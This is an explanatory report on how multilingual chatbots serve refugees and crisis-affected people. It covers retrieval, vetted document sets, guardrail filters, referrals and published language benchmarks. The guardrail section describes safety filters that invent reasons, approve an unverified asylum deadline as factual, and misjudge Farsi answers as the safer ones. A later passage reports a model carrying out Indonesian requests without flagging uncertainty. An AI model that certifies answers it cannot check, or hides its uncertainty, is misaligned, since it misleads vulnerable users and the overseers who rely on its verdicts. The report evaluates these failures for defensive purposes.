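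A chatbot that searches in both the local language and English doesn't have to guess which one the fact is in. Park and colleagues combined local and English wording in one query and got better results than with English alone. This method requires no change to the search engine or the collection it searches, so a developer could adopt it easily. It might also have helped with the Hindi news questions, where chatbots often failed to find the Hindi article.

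A search can find the right page and still rank it too low. *All Languages Matter* (2026) reports that ranking software favours pages in English and in the language of the query, but the refugee in Warsaw who asks in Ukrainian about Polish rules needs a page in Polish. The paper proposes training the software to favour documents that lead to better answers. A page's language still matters after ranking, since *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) found that models cited the same document more accurately when it was in English.

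More local pages can also mean more propaganda. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, blame low-quality and state-controlled sources for the high Russian and Chinese failure rates in NewsGuard's seven-language audit. A chatbot that searches in two languages can at least compare the accounts and tell the user when they conflict. It also needs to compare dates, because an old evacuation notice on a municipal website is genuine and local but could endanger people who follow it.

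### Collections that aid organisations check

An aid organisation can limit a chatbot to documents it has approved. Alternatives Humanitaires describes a system that searches those documents, after which the model writes an answer from the results. This keeps out most propaganda. It also suits language models, which did far better on ECLeKTic when they had the relevant passage.

ABC News reported in 2024 that Signpost, the International Rescue Committee's information service, works with local organisations that check its chatbots' answers. In one example, a woman from El Salvador needed shelter while travelling through Mexico with her son, and the chatbot listed providers in the area.

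Even so, about a quarter of the results in Signpost's early pilots did not meet its standards. The organisation has not published a comparison with an ordinary chatbot, so it is unclear how much the approved documents helped.

Even information that someone has checked can go out of date in a crisis, for example if a shelter closes. ABC News warned that a chatbot unaware of such a change could give dangerous information. An organisation could give each piece of information an expiry time, perhaps a few hours for a road and a month for a legal procedure, after which the chatbot would stop presenting it as current. But someone would have to keep the information up to date, and the people who know which roads are open may themselves be evacuating.

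### More training text

Developers can also train a model on more text in the language. In the experiment by Oji and colleagues, this raised a small model's accuracy in Persian from 26% to 47%. Zhang and colleagues looked at five larger models adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic. All five answered local questions better in that language than in English, whereas general-purpose models did about equally well in both languages or better in English.

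The Greek and Polish models given extra training had a knowledge gap 0.32 to 0.44 larger than general-purpose models. For Persian and Arabic, the gap was 0.16 smaller. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extra training improved the Persian and Arabic models' command of the language without adding much local knowledge. They compared each model with an average of general-purpose models rather than with the model it started from, so some of the difference may have existed before the extra training.

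In an announcement about its Bengaluru office, Anthropic says AI models still do better in English than in Indian languages, and that it has collected better training data in ten of them, including Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. It reports improvements but gives no figures in the announcement. Better training data could help a model understand a badly typed message or explain a notice more clearly. It can't inform the model about a flood that starts after training, and if the added text comes mainly from state media, the model may learn their account of events.

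### Filters that check the answers

An organisation can also run each answer through a second program, called a guardrail or safety filter, that checks it against written rules. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a study by Mozilla.ai, which makes open-source AI tools, tested whether such filters treat languages equally. The researchers wrote 30 questions that asylum seekers or the officials interviewing them might ask, and used each in English and Farsi, making 60 scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Mistral Small answered them.

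Three filters then checked every answer twice, once against rules in English and once against the same rules in Farsi. The rules required, for example, that an answer take account of detention risks and indicate if a procedure might have changed. One of the researchers, who is fluent in Farsi and has worked on refugee issues, also scored the answers. The table averages the published scores for the three chatbots. FlowJudge scores from 1 to 5 and Glider from 0 to 4, and safer answers score higher.

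| Scored by | Farsi answers | English answers |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher, on FlowJudge's scale | 3.84 | 4.19 |
| FlowJudge, English rules | 4.64 | 4.40 |
| FlowJudge, Farsi rules | 4.71 | 4.79 |
| Researcher, on Glider's scale | 2.95 | 3.33 |
| Glider, English rules | 1.79 | 2.43 |
| Glider, Farsi rules | 1.54 | 1.69 |

The researcher scored the Farsi answers lower for every chatbot. But FlowJudge, using English rules, scored them higher on average, so an organisation relying on it would have thought Farsi speakers were getting the safer answers.

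Glider was too strict in both languages, and translating the rules changed its scores by at least two points for 22 to 32 of the 60 answers, depending on the chatbot. FlowJudge's scores changed that much for at most two answers, but this is weak evidence of consistency because it gave nearly every answer a high score. The third filter, GPT-5 nano, gave only a pass or a fail, and on average it changed its verdict on 6 to 13 answers.

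The filters also invented reasons, more often when the rules or the conversation were in Farsi. Glider criticised an answer for misusing names that did not appear in it, and once assumed without evidence that the user was Syrian. An Iranian in Milan asked how long they had to appeal a rejected asylum claim. The chatbots said around 15 or 30 days, and their Farsi and English answers did not always agree. FlowJudge could not look up the deadline but still approved Gemini's answer as factual.

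The researchers used 30 questions and one human marker, and ran two of the filters only once, so the exact scores matter less than the failures. They recommended giving filters a search tool, adding examples in each language to the rules and having the filters flag uncertainty.

*From Evaluation to Guardrails* (2026) describes a trial of the search tool at a conference in June 2026. Thirty-five participants compared filters with and without the tool, and the filters agreed on 90% of verdicts. In one case, the search exposed a factual error that the other filter had missed. The 90% is hard to interpret because GPT-5 nano made only 0.2 tool calls per run, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 4.1. If a filter rarely searches, its verdicts will resemble those of a filter that can't. Agreement also doesn't show that either verdict was right.

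### Declining to answer and sending people to a service

When a chatbot can't find a current source, it can decline to answer and name a service that may know. Advice such as "Contact the local authorities" is too vague, and it could be dangerous for an undocumented family. A useful referral gives the service's name and contact details, the languages its staff speak, and the date somebody last checked this information.

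Whether declining is better depends on whether the person can get through. Using the earlier scoring, an answer that is right with probability *p* is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*c*, where *c* is the harm of a wrong answer relative to the good of a right one. If the person reaches the service in time with probability *r*, and the service is always right, declining is better when

*r* > *p* − (1 − *p*)*c*

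Suppose a chatbot would be right 80% of the time. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, declining and referring people to a hotline is better only if more than 60% of them would get through. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm, the threshold falls to 20%. At more than four times, declining is better even if nobody gets through. So when the hotline is down, a chatbot should still decline to say which path is free of mines, but it could give its best information on clinic hours and say how old that information is.

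A chatbot could also give general first-aid advice from an approved document while sending the user to a medical line, and list an SMS number or a radio frequency in case the line is dead. However, the list of working services has to be as current as the list of roads.

To decline at the right moment, a model must also detect its own uncertainty, and its ability to do so may vary by language. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026) describes research that Anthropic published in July 2026, in which Claude tended to carry out requests in Indonesian without flagging its uncertainty. This account is secondhand and does not report how often this happened.

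Native speakers can catch errors that software misses, as the Bulgarian reviewer of the generated warnings did, but checking takes time. The International Rescue Committee says its early pilots raised staff productivity by nearly 70%, with staff checking every answer before sending it. With that gain, a worker who used to answer 50 messages a day could answer about 85. If a disaster multiplied the number of messages by five, most people would still have to wait for an answer.

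The Borgen Project reports that Signpost's users receive answers in less than 24 hours. That is soon enough for someone asking how to enrol a child in school, but people asking about rising water need an answer much faster. Reviewers are also hardest to find for languages that few trained staff speak, and the chatbot's answers in those languages probably need the most checking.

The International Rescue Committee has responded by designing agents that detect when a question is beyond their limits and reply directly only once they have proved reliable. An organisation could judge reliability separately for each language and topic, so that its chatbot answers questions about school enrolment in Spanish by itself while a person checks every answer about asylum in Pashto.

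People who have to wait for a reply benefit from knowing that their message arrived. A refugee volunteer in Thailand told UNHCR that people often wonder whether their message has arrived, and UNHCR's CareLine system now confirms that it has. An automatic confirmation costs little and is easy to check in every language. Passing messages to staff creates another risk, because an organisation that stores them holds sensitive information about vulnerable people.

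### What companies publish

An organisation choosing a model can check the results its developer reports. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page gives scores on Global-MMLU, a translated set of exam questions, for 14 languages besides English. For five of those languages, the table shows the percentage by which each model fell below its own English score.

| Model | Spanish | Arabic | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba |
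|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 6.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 6.0 | 13.0 |

The strongest model has almost no gap, while Haiku 5.5 scores 13% lower in Yoruba than in English. If an aid organisation picks a small model to save money, the loss in quality may therefore fall mostly on people who speak low-resource languages.

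Even Fable 5.2's small loss in Yoruba is weak evidence of how well it would inform Yoruba speakers about a crisis. A model could score as well in Yoruba as in English and still know little about Nigeria in either language, as Afolabi and colleagues found with official statistics. The scores also exclude questions that the model did not answer or that a safety filter blocked, up to 1.7% of the total, so they can't show whether refusals differ between languages. The table does not include Amharic, Burmese, Pashto or Ukrainian.

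System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, can be less detailed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives Mythos 5's average accuracy as 93.2% on Global-MMLU, 92.9% on a test of Indian languages and 90.5% on INCLUDE, which uses questions from regional exams. Averages like these can hide a serious failure in one language. Global-MMLU covers 42 languages, and a model that scored 94% in 41 of them and 60% in the last would still average 93.2%.

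Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, states that "output quality varies by language". According to the card, the company's compliance framework deals with systemic risks and covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The card mentions no duty to report accuracy by language, and it is unclear whether either set of rules contains one.

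Anthropic is also working with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project on tests of locally relevant tasks in India, in fields such as farming and law. An aid organisation would learn more from the results of tests like these, if they were published separately for each language, than from another average of exam scores.
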